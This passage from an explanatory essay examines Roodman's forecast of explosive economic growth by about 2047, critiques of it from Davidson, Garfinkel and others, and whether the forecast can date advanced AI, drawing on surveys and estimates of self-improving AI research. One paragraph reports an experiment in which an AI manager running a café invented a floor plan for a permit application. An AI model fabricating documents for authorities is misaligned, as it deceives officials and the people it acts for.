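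The next generation starts with four times as much output, so it can add four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, so output is multiplied by 3 × 3 = 9 and reaches 36. In the generation after that, each input would gain 36 units and reach 42, and output would be 42 × 42 = 1,764.

| Generation | Output with investment in technology | Output if technology stays at 1 |
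|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,764 | 8 |

If technology never improved, output would grow at a constant rate, doubling every generation, as the last column shows. The acceleration in this example therefore comes from investing in technology.

### Solow's alternative

Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, which economists still teach, doesn't produce the acceleration. In a typical version, people reinvest output in capital and skills, but technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates that the model doesn't explain. Extra machines for the same number of workers add less and less output, so the economy settles into steady growth at a pace set by those fixed rates. Solow also distinguished the claim that a quantity will eventually exceed any bound from the stronger claim that it will do so soon.

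Roodman objects that Solow's model assumes steady growth rather than deriving it. A fixed rate of technological progress implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how much it innovates, which is hard to believe over thousands of years. When he let output feed back into every input, the economy almost always exploded or decayed instead of growing steadily. In one simulation, population starts at 1 and technology, capital and skills each start at 0.03117. Output becomes infinite around the year 1800, a date he picked to resemble real history. If those three start at 0.03107, which is 0.3% lower, the economy never takes off.

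Solow's assumption fits the steady growth of American output per person since 1820, and Roodman admits that no equally simple theory explains this steadiness. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that steady population growth is the ultimate cause. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at a fairly steady rate. Roodman concludes that the steadiness could be a temporary departure from the long-run acceleration or the start of a lasting slowdown, and his theory alone isn't enough to determine which.

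A common objection to the feedback loop is that new ideas are getting harder to find. For example, it costs more and more to keep computer chips improving at the same pace. Growth could still explode, because a larger economy can also afford more research.

Roodman measures how much harder ideas become to find by how much the productivity of research spending changes when technology improves by 1%. A figure of −1 means that productivity falls by about 1%. In his example economy, growth can still explode if the figure is above about −9. He adapted a well-known study of American research between 1930 and 2015 and got about −3. The fit to GWP since 10,000 BCE implies roughly +0.2, which gives no clear sign that ideas have become harder to find over the very long run. The threshold of −9 depends on values he chose for illustration, such as how much output goes into raising and supporting people.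 The example shows that growth can explode even as research gets harder, but not that the real economy meets the conditions.

### What infinity might mean

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equations are being applied to conditions in which something they leave out becomes important.

The equations leave out delay by treating innovation as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, and an economy that advances in separate steps never reaches infinity, as the doubling example shows. But it still reaches enormous numbers within a few steps, so a model that allows for delay still predicts explosive growth.

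Roodman considers AI the most likely cause of such an explosion because computers' basic operations are about a million times faster than the brain's, and researchers are getting better at making computers work like brains. AI might therefore open up major new kinds of production. He also imagines AI systems doing the economic accounts a century from now and counting the welfare of artificial minds as part of GWP.

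The model also leaves out changes in behaviour. It uses fixed rules for how much output people invest in each input, though people would presumably change their plans if the economy started growing by 30% a year.

Limits on natural resources could change the outcome most. Roodman added natural resources to his simulated economy as a fifth input, which replenishes itself by 0.1% a year while production uses it up. The slow growth in resources helps at first, and the economic explosion arrives about 1,000 years earlier than in the same simulation without them. Then the economy exhausts its resources, and output collapses to almost nothing.

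Roodman hopes this is unrealistic. People might avoid the collapse, for example, by switching to energy sources that don't damage the climate and using them to clean water and store carbon. But the simulation shows that a model of accelerating growth need not end in infinity, so he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss all such models because the simplest ones do.

He concludes that the human economy is unstable, and that GWP might some day soar, plunge or do both. On this reading, the acceleration he measured cannot continue much past the middle of the century, but we can't tell from the 2047 date whether it will end in a slowdown, an enormous boom or a collapse.

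## How well does the growth record support that model?

Roodman's model closely matches past output. When he simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. But he chose the parameters to fit the same data, so the match is only weak evidence that the model can predict new data.

### Predicting each figure from earlier ones

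Roodman also ran a harder test, using only earlier data to predict output at a given date. For 1820, he fitted the model to the figures up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there. Actual world output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated this for other dates from 1600 to 2019, giving 14 results in all.

If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly from 0 to 100%, without clusters of high or low ones. But the results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, even though the fit for 1870 included the fast growth up to 1820. If the results were independent, three in a row that high would occur somewhere among 14 dates only about 1% of the time. The four results since 1990 were all low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than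 the model predicts.

The high results suggest that growth can jump more abruptly than the model allows, which makes any forecast date less certain but doesn't move it earlier or later. The low results are stronger evidence against the 2047 forecast because they are the most recent, and they suggest that the date is too early.

### Starting from 7%

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, based the strongest objection to the date on the recent shortfall in growth. The model does not separately account for recent growth rates, and it predicted growth of about 7% for 2020. World growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous twenty years, and the richest economies were growing at about 2%.

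The starting rate matters a great deal. In the simple version of the model, without random shocks, the time it takes to reach 30% growth from a starting rate g is

(1/g − 1/0.30) / 0.55 years

| Growth in 2020 | Years to 30% growth | Davidson's simulated median |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (the model's prediction) | 20 | 2043 |
| 3.5% (the world's recent average) | 46 | about 2075 |
| 2% (the richest economies) | 85 | 2110 or later |

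Davidson tried two ways of forcing the model to start at 2%. One gave a median of 2110, and the other gave medians between 2120 and 2140.

The delay is so long because the growth rate doubles slowly at first. Going from 2% to 7% and going from 7% to 24% each take a little under two doublings, but in the simple model the first takes 65 years and the second takes 18. A forecast that starts at 7% leaves out the first 65 years.

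It isn't clear which starting rate to use. The model describes world output, which favours 3.5%, but some of that growth comes from countries such as China catching up with richer ones, which can't continue forever. Davidson did not claim that the adjusted models were better, since recent decades may have been unusually slow, but he gave them more weight than the original when judging from the growth record alone.

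Growth since 2020 has not supported the original forecast. World output fell in the first year of the pandemic and rebounded in 2021, but growth then returned to roughly its old pace. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put it at 3.3% for 2024 in its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports later IMF figures of 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. The IMF says investment in AI infrastructure has offset much of the damage from high oil prices. So far, AI has therefore helped to keep world growth at about 3% rather than raise it towards 7%.

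Whenever growth falls short of the model's prediction, the predicted explosion recedes. With the parameters unchanged, it moves back each year by

1 − (actual growth / predicted growth)

With actual growth at 3.1% and predicted growth at 7%, the model's date for 30% growth moves back by about 0.56 years, or nearly seven months, for every year that passes. Davidson similarly noted that anyone who had relied on the model over the last few decades would have seen that date keep moving back.

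### Fewer children in richer countries

Davidson thinks the model overpredicts because the feedback loop from output to people to ideas has broken. Around 1880, in a change known as the demographic transition, families in the industrial countries began having fewer children even as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people.

Davidson's report on explosive growth uses this model to explain the growth record. According to its abstract, as quoted in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, rising output increased the stocks of labour, capital and technology over the last 10,000 years, so growth accelerated. The acceleration faded once population stopped responding to output. In the report, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson writes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. He sees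 no sign of this growth speeding up and some sign of it slowing down.

The rival account comes from semi-endogenous growth models, in which technology improves because people do research, but each further improvement takes more research than the one before. The study of American research that Roodman adapted implies that research productivity falls by about 3% when technology improves by 1%. If so, the amount of research has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year.

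This explains why a much larger population has not produced much faster growth in the leading economies. The world had more than four times as many people in 2019 as in 1913, and a larger share of them did research, but harder problems used up the extra effort. The same model predicts a slowdown once the number of researchers stops growing. Writing g for the rate of technological progress,

dg/dt = −3g²

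Roodman's equation for the growth rate of output has the same form, but with +0.55 in place of −3. This means that 1/g falls by 0.55 every year in his model until growth explodes, whereas it rises by 3 every year in this one. Technology that starts out improving by 1% a year improves by 0.5% a year after about 33 years and by 0.25% after a century. Under this model, growth gradually slows as world population levels off, rather than exploding or staying steady forever.

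The semi-endogenous account was Davidson's default forecast, unless something such as AI made output increase the number of minds again.

Roodman's loop can run without population growth, because richer societies can also pay for more research. Davidson accepts that output can explode in Roodman's model even with a constant population, but he argues that this takes more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with the steady growth of the last hundred years. His argument seems stronger, because rich countries have devoted more and more effort to research over that period, and their growth should have sped up if research alone could keep the loop going.

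Roodman's best reply is that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and the current one may too. The seventy years since 1950 are a small part of a record that starts in 10,000 BCE, but they include nearly four of its roughly 15.5 doublings in world output. In Roodman's model each doubling should raise the growth rate by almost half, so nearly four doublings without a lasting increase are a substantial part of the evidence.

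### One smooth curve or several jumps

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that a few separate accelerations, each with its own causes, fit the record of the more distant past about as well as the model's single continuous acceleration. Foragers on the move could accumulate little capital. Farmers could clear land, breed better animals and save seed, but they still depended on muscle, wind and wood. Industrial economies had coal, organised research and widespread schooling. Garfinkel doubted that one equation with fixed parameters could describe all three kinds of economy.

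The industrial revolution may have had a separate cause. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal stayed cheap, so it paid to invent machines that replaced workers. The same machines might have lost money in a country with low wages and expensive fuel. World population also surged between 1500 and 1800, partly because potatoes and maize reached the Old World from the Americas. That could happen only once, so the growth just before industrialisation may look more like the start of a general acceleration than it was.

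Garfinkel tested this by fitting an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700. The range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5. An exponent of zero means ordinary exponential growth, so the figures don't clearly show any acceleration. But the top of the range is close to Roodman's 0.55, so they don't rule out substantial acceleration either. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the population figures are so poor.

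Roodman replied that much of the critique addressed too narrow a claim. Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output (B = 1), which is roughly what the economist Michael Kremer had found in an earlier study of population. But growth accelerates to infinity with any B above zero. At B = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. At B = 0.55, output has to grow about 3.5-fold for the growth rate to double, which delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

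He also objected that people were comparing theories by eye. Any curve fits the data if every mismatch counts as random error, so a fair comparison requires each theory to specify what the errors should look like. His own model does this, which let him show that it fails in the nineteenth century. Nobody had offered an equally explicit theory in which growth accelerates in bursts.

Roodman nevertheless found separate bursts quite plausible. He especially liked Garfinkel's evidence from radiocarbon dating, which suggests that farming brought separate population surges in different regions. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that the bursts are over.

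The dispute therefore matters more for when an explosion would happen than for whether one is possible. On a smooth curve, the growth rate indicates how close the explosion is. If growth comes in bursts, it can stay steady for a long time until someone finds a new way to produce things, and a forecaster can't predict the date of that discovery from past output.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson did try to derive a date from the bursts. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he treated history as a series of growth modes, in each of which output grows at a constant rate until a faster mode takes over. His figures go back to two million BCE. The table shows his preferred version, in which each mode blends into the next.

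| Mode | Time for output to double | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

In his interpretation, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. Most fast-growing activities slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them. Very rarely, one transforms the economy instead, and total growth speeds up to match it.

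The model missed the historical figures by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve, which went to infinity in 2004. The model fits better partly because it has more parameters to adjust. Hanson also ran a better test, fitting the model to only the earlier data and predicting the rest. Using figures up to 1900, a simpler version that adds four modes together predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such models are worse at predicting dates than growth rates.

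He estimated when the next mode would begin by assuming that the industrial mode would first produce about as much growth as earlier modes did. The estimated date depends on which earlier mode he uses for comparison and how he measures growth.

| Version | Growth measured by | Possible dates of the next transition |
|---|---|---|
| Four modes added together | Total output | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 |
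| Three modes blended | Total output | 1976, 1996, 2072 |
| Three modes blended | The dominant mode's own output | 2067, 2075, 2120 |

The last date in each row treats the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, which is a doubtful assumption. The dates span two centuries, and three of them are before 2000. Hanson concluded that a very dramatic change would probably come within the next century.

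Hanson's estimate of the next growth rate is even stranger. Each new mode had cut the doubling time by a factor of 140 to 250, so a similar cut from 6.3 years would give a doubling time of one to two and a half weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67-million-fold in a year. He expected such growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

His preferred model has also overestimated recent growth. It puts 2020 halfway through a transition, when the growth rate is the average of the old mode's 0.1% and the new mode's 11%, so it implies growth of about 5.5% that year and more afterwards. Actual growth has been closer to 3%. This overestimate is smaller than Roodman's.

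In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky accepts that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and calls Hanson's extrapolation a best guess at what happens if they do. He points out that growth could accelerate dramatically this century whether history followed distinct modes or Roodman's smooth curve, so rejecting the curve doesn't imply that growth will stay at 3%. That is fair, but two or three past transitions are far too few to predict when the next one will come.

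### Evidence from a few papyri

All these models depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. An essay in the magazine Asterisk traces the income estimates for the Roman Empire in the current version of Maddison's dataset to a 2009 paper by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen. They had one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt for the century up to about 150 CE. They had three sources for the wages of unskilled workers: an imperial price edict and two groups of papyri. From these they estimated that the empire produced the equivalent of 50 million tons of wheat a year at its peak in the middle of the second century, and the dataset uses that result for the year 1.

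The economic historian Gregory Clark called Maddison's figures before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". He pointed out that English labourers in the 1440s earned several times what they needed to survive, while Maddison's estimates put medieval incomes much lower. Maddison's defenders say that putting numbers on the past makes scholars state their assumptions so that others can correct them, as happened when newer British estimates replaced the ones Clark attacked.

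Errors of this kind hardly affect the 2047 date, since Roodman's median moved by only three or four years when he changed the ancient figures. But they matter a lot for whether growth followed one smooth curve or several jumps. In Roodman's series, output grew 3.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that pace, it would have grown about 4,000-fold over the 10,000 years before that period, but the series shows only 49-fold growth. Growth therefore seems to have sped up long before factories existed, as a smooth curve requires.

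If output in the year 1 was twice as high as estimated, growth over the next 1,500 years falls to 1.8-fold, equivalent to about 43-fold over 10,000 years, while growth over the previous 10,000 years rises to 98-fold. Growth then no longer accelerates between the two periods, so the record supports a long, fairly steady farming age instead of a smooth curve. A handful of wages and prices can't rule out a twofold error in that one figure.

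Modern figures have a different problem. Conventional statistics may miss improvements in quality, so growth may be much faster than it looks, which could in principle reconcile the recent record with Roodman's model. Asterisk describes the economist William Nordhaus's work on the price of light. In 1800 an average worker had to work 5.4 hours to buy a certain amount of light, and by 1992 the same amount took less than half a second of work. Nordhaus recalculated wages on the assumption that other goods had improved too, though most of them by less than light.

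| Estimate of American growth per person, 1800–1992 | Total increase | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional figures | 1,363% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus's cautious assumptions | 4,000% | 1.9% |
| Nordhaus's generous assumptions | 19,000% | 2.7% |

Even the generous assumptions add only about 1.3 percentage points a year, whereas Roodman's model overpredicts growth by about four. When a reader suggested that statistics might miss recent growth from new products such as the iPhone, Davidson replied that statistics for the 1700s and 1800s missed new products too, so a correction would probably raise past growth as well. Raising growth in both periods wouldn't produce the recent acceleration that the model requires.

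### 13 November 2026

Von Foerster's 1960 forecast of infinite population is the only extrapolation of this kind whose date has recently passed. He chose the day as a joke because it was his birthday, and the world population when it arrived was somewhat more than 8 billion.

Nobody had expected the curve to hold all the way to infinity, but it went wrong almost at once. The population growth rate peaked within a decade of the paper and has fallen ever since, even though there was enough output to support more people. It fell because, as Davidson says, people began choosing to have fewer children. This change could not have been predicted from the curve's close fit to two millennia of data.

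Roodman avoided this failure by using output instead of population. But accelerating curves for output have also predicted dates that proved wrong. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a simple curve explains 99.6% of the variation in world output from the year 1 to 1973, but that curve becomes infinite in 1987. It reaches the actual output of the year 2000 in about 1981. The paper presents a different curve as the better model of output, but the example shows that a curve can fit past output closely and still predict later output badly.

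| Curve | Quantity | Data up to | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | about 1960 | 2026 |
| *A Compact Mathematical Model* | Output | 1973 | 1987 |
| Hanson's comparison curve | Output | 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman | Output | 2019 | 2047 |

The curves come from different methods and data, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the three dates for output get later as the data series get longer, as one would expect if growth had stopped accelerating and each new curve had to fit more years without an explosion.

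The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted von Foerster's curve to data up to 2023 and found that it describes population only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, population followed a curve that also accelerated, but so slowly that it would not have reached infinity until 3130. Around 1700 the pace quadrupled, which he attributes to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. This supports a compromise between Roodman and Garfinkel, in which growth accelerated gradually for most of history but broke from that trend at least once.

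The faster curve reaches infinity in 2030, four years after von Foerster's date. It gives about 37 billion people for 2023, when the actual number was 8.06 billion. Yakovenko therefore changed the formula so that population can't become infinite, and he reads 2030 as the year population peaks, at 8.23 billion. His new curve then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

The new date deserves little confidence. The altered formula always peaks in the year the original went to infinity, so the timing of the peak follows from the choice of formula. Population was still growing by about 1% a year around 2020. If it has kept growing at close to that rate, it has already passed 8.23 billion or is about to, several years before the supposed peak.

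## Does a date for explosive growth tell us when advanced AI will arrive?

Some people have used Roodman's projection to date advanced AI, by an argument with two premises:

1. World output will be growing by 30% a year or more by around the 2040s.
2. Only advanced AI could make it grow that fast.

They conclude that advanced AI will arrive by about the same time.

If advanced AI has to come before explosive growth, the chance that it has arrived by a given year is at least as high as the chance that growth has become explosive by then. Someone who accepts a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043 should therefore give advanced AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2043. The argument doesn't show how much earlier AI might arrive.

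The date of explosive growth is doubtful. When Davidson announced his Open Philanthropy report in 2021, he wrote that Roodman's model put explosive growth a couple of decades away, but starting the model from recent growth rates delays it to about 2075 or later.

The claim that only AI could cause such growth is stronger. Davidson mentions two other developments that might make population rise with output again, human cloning and a return to the large families of the past. Neither looks fast enough. Even if population grew by 4% a year, about twice the peak rate reached in 1968, output per person would have to grow by 25% a year for total output to grow by 30%. Children also take around twenty years to become workers.

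### The loop behind the projection

Davidson's main objection is that the argument is circular. Roodman's equation describes growth while a feedback loop is working, in which more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output again. Davidson thinks that loop broke around 1880. AI could restart it in a new form. More output would pay for more computers, and the AI systems running on them would produce more ideas, which would raise output again.

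The equation can't be used to predict when the loop will restart, because it describes a loop that is already running. Anyone who uses it to forecast when AI will arrive is therefore assuming that AI, or something with the same effect, is already here.

Explosive growth could come decades after the AI that causes it. By a rough calculation, if AI restarted the loop at its historical strength, growth would take about 46 years to rise from the recent 3.5% a year to 30%. The wait might be shorter if people quickly ran as many AI systems as the economy could support. Growth might then jump straight to the 7% that the model predicts for an economy of roughly today's size, and reach 30% about 20 years later.

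| AI restarts the loop in | 30% growth, starting from 7% | 30% growth, starting from 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2050 | 2076 |
| 2050 | 2070 | 2096 |
| 2080 | 2100 | 2126 |

The date of AI's arrival is an input to every row, so the growth model can't predict it. The model's own date of 2043 for 30% growth amounts to assuming that the loop was at full strength in about 2020.

The waits of 20 and 46 years are also unreliable, because a loop that runs through AI could be much faster or slower than one that runs through people. Developers can copy an AI system far faster than people can raise a child, but the systems might be expensive to run, research might get harder more quickly, and people might refuse to hand over some tasks.

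The growth record still shows that large accelerations are possible. World growth rose from a small fraction of 1% a year in the ancient world to over 3% in the twentieth century, so it would be a mistake to treat 3% as a natural ceiling. Someone who looked only at the last 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries might give explosive growth almost no chance, and the longer record is a good reason to give it a higher chance.

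Davidson thinks the model is useful for indicating that growth could accelerate dramatically, but otherwise not very informative. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy weighed the long-run growth record against several objections, including that 30% growth is unprecedented, and found explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

This reply mostly supports a claim about AI's effects. The chance of explosive growth by 2100 is roughly

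(chance that capable enough AI arrives in time) × (chance that such AI makes growth explosive)

Economic history bears mainly on the second factor, the chance that advanced AI would lead to explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that puts this chance at about 50% for AI that can broadly replace human labour. A forecaster has to use evidence about AI to estimate the chance that such AI arrives in time. If that estimate is 80%, the forecaster should give explosive growth about a 40% chance.

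### From capability to output

Advanced AI could arrive years before any explosive growth it causes. Many of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Local opposition can also cause delays. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

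AI could also change the world a great deal without changing GDP much. GDP counts what people pay, and Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that chatbots are worth far more to their users than AI companies earn from them. They also consider that one company or government might gain AI vastly superior to everyone else's. That could shift power between countries long before it changed world output. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that some respondents who expected high growth doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant measure, because the economy might expand into space or the United States might no longer exist.

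Patel thinks people exaggerate the delay. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities that would make them valuable. He argues that skilled immigrants find useful work quickly, and companies hire strangers all the time, even though it is hard to tell who is good and a bad hire is costly. An AI system with human-level abilities should be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and the firm could run more copies of one that worked well.

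Patel argues that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on such systems, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of somewhat more than $50 billion a year, hundreds of times less than those wages.

Programming supports his view, because programmers took up AI agents quickly once the agents could do the work. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes this in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). He says that in December 2025, tens of thousands of programmers found within a few weeks that they could finally leave Claude Opus 4.5 to do large projects alone.

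Two experiments by Andon Labs test the idea more directly. The company put AI models in charge of real businesses, so slow adoption can't explain the results. An AI manager in Stockholm hired two baristas for a café and arranged its electricity. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and sometimes forgot to order the day's food. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés run by people fail too, so the mistakes are better evidence of the AI's limits than the losses are.

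Models of the same period did extremely well on clearly specified professional tasks. On OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers 44 occupations, Wiblin reports that graders preferred the human professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the graders were AI systems. But on AA-Briefcase, a test built around a month of messy office work, the same model completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. A firm that tried such a system and kept its staff may therefore have been right that the system could not replace them.

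Patel's comparison with immigrants is weaker outside office work. Immigrants can lift boxes and repair pipes, but even they often have to wait for a visa or professional licence. A fully capable doctor who moves abroad may be unable to practise for years.

The disagreement affects what we can infer from current growth. If Patel is right, growth of about 3% is evidence that AI systems still lack something important, and growth should rise soon after they gain it. If adoption takes decades however capable the systems are, growth would stay near 3% for a long time after AGI arrived, so the current rate is very weak evidence about what AI systems lack.

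Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, both less than half a percentage point a year. Either slow adoption or missing abilities could explain these results. They are also weak evidence about the effects of capable agents, which had existed for only a small part of the previous three years.

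### Growth forecasts for a world with rapid AI progress

Economists and AI experts mostly don't expect explosive growth even if AI becomes very capable soon. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent track records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public.

Survey respondents answered questions about American growth in general and in a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, AI researchers complete years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if an AI system was as cheap and reliable as a person, but respondents were told that regulation and other obstacles might still delay its use.

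| Group | Median growth forecast for 2045–2049 | Median in the rapid scenario | Typical 80% range in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

An economy growing by 5.3% a year doubles in about 13 years, compared with less than three at 30%. If the medians are right, AI could outperform people at most tasks for over fifteen years without causing explosive growth, and a forecaster waiting for such growth would have missed the arrival of advanced AI.

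The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Besides slow adoption, their reasons for expecting modest growth included an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought growth could suffer if many people left the workforce.

The rapid-scenario forecasts may be too low. The survey page prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to them. Respondents who departed from the scenario most often imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, so some of the forecasts may be for a world without very capable robots. A few AI experts also expected growth well above 10%, which the medians don't show.

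Karger and colleagues then measured where the variation in the economists' forecasts came from. For growth in 2045–2049, about 80% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 19% from disagreement about how much the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. Some of the 19% may be disagreement about AI, since two economists could accept the same scenario and picture different systems. But 19% is so much larger than 0.3% that agreement about AI timelines would probably leave most of the disagreement about growth in place.

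### Why the growth forecasts differ so much

Published estimates vary even more widely, mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much human work AI can replace. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that realistic near-term adoption adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At the other extreme, productivity can grow by more than 18% a year in Anton Korinek's model of an economy after AGI.

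Davidson's argument for explosive growth starts with labour. At present, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many people to work with them. If AI and robots did all the work, people could expand the workforce by building more of both, so doubling the machines would double output.

For example, suppose machines worth $3 produce $1 of output a year, and people invest a quarter of all output in more machines. If we ignore wear and tear, the number of machines grows by

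1/4 × 1/3 ≈ 8% a year

If technology improved enough to double what each machine produced, growth would double to about 17%. A 3.6-fold improvement would raise growth to 30%. Higher output would also pay for more research, which would improve the technology further, so growth could keep speeding up.

The argument is much weaker if people still have to do some essential tasks. Suppose a product requires 100 hours of work, AI takes over 80 of them at almost no cost, and all the workers move to the remaining 20. Output rises fivefold at most and then stops rising until someone automates another task.

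A fivefold rise would mean growth of about 5.5% a year if it took thirty years, but about 31% a year if it took six. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that even partial automation could cause a short surge of explosive growth, especially if the automation takes less than ten years.

Physical work may be the largest obstacle. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* argues that automating every remote job probably wouldn't cause explosive growth by itself, because most jobs require action in the physical world. If remote work made up a third of all working hours, the calculation above would give at most a 50% rise in output. Robots could remove this limit, but people would first have to build them, along with the factories and power stations they need. Some economists in the survey argued that such construction takes many years, which is one of several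 limits on the potential for explosive growth.

### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

AI research has its own feedback loop, which could speed up AI progress long before the wider economy changes. Better AI systems help researchers improve algorithms, and better algorithms make the next systems more capable. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power.

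They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They measure the efficiency of algorithms by how little computing power developers need to train a system of a given capability. The loop then has three steps:

1. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise the capability score by about 0.065 points.
2. Each extra point makes AI research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
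3. Each 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. The estimate rests on the fact that research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled every year.

The loop sustains itself only if the extra 0.065 points raise research effort by at least another 1%, or about 15% per full point.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. The average gain per point is then

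4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

If each point had raised their productivity by 15%, it would have risen more than ninefold. With a gain of only 9% a point, an initial 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AI can therefore speed up AI research considerably even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself, which is compatible with METR's later conclusion that AI development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before.

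Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would put the true average further below 15%. But that figure is an average since February 2025, and the effect of each extra point has probably been rising. The researchers don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The estimate also leaves out the revenue that more capable AI brings in, which pays for more chips and so makes AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already evident inside AI companies, although investors still provide much of the funding. It is a small version of the loop that Davidson thinks AI could restart across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly than the one inside AI research.

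Research may also get harder as fast as the tools improve. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some doctoral work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. Yet progress in the field had stayed roughly constant over that decade. Wiblin adds that a company that automated all its researchers would still have limited chips for experiments.

Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might hardly change world economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid. AI might then improve rapidly at software and mathematics but remain poor at running a café.

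This could end abruptly if the narrow systems found a way for AI to learn efficiently on the job. Growth could then accelerate soon after AI gained this ability, which is the one forecasters most often list as missing.

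## Why do published medians lie decades apart?

Published medians for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116. Most come from asking people for a date, in a survey or on a forecasting site, so they are judgements rather than extrapolations of economic growth, even when they fall close to Roodman's 2047.

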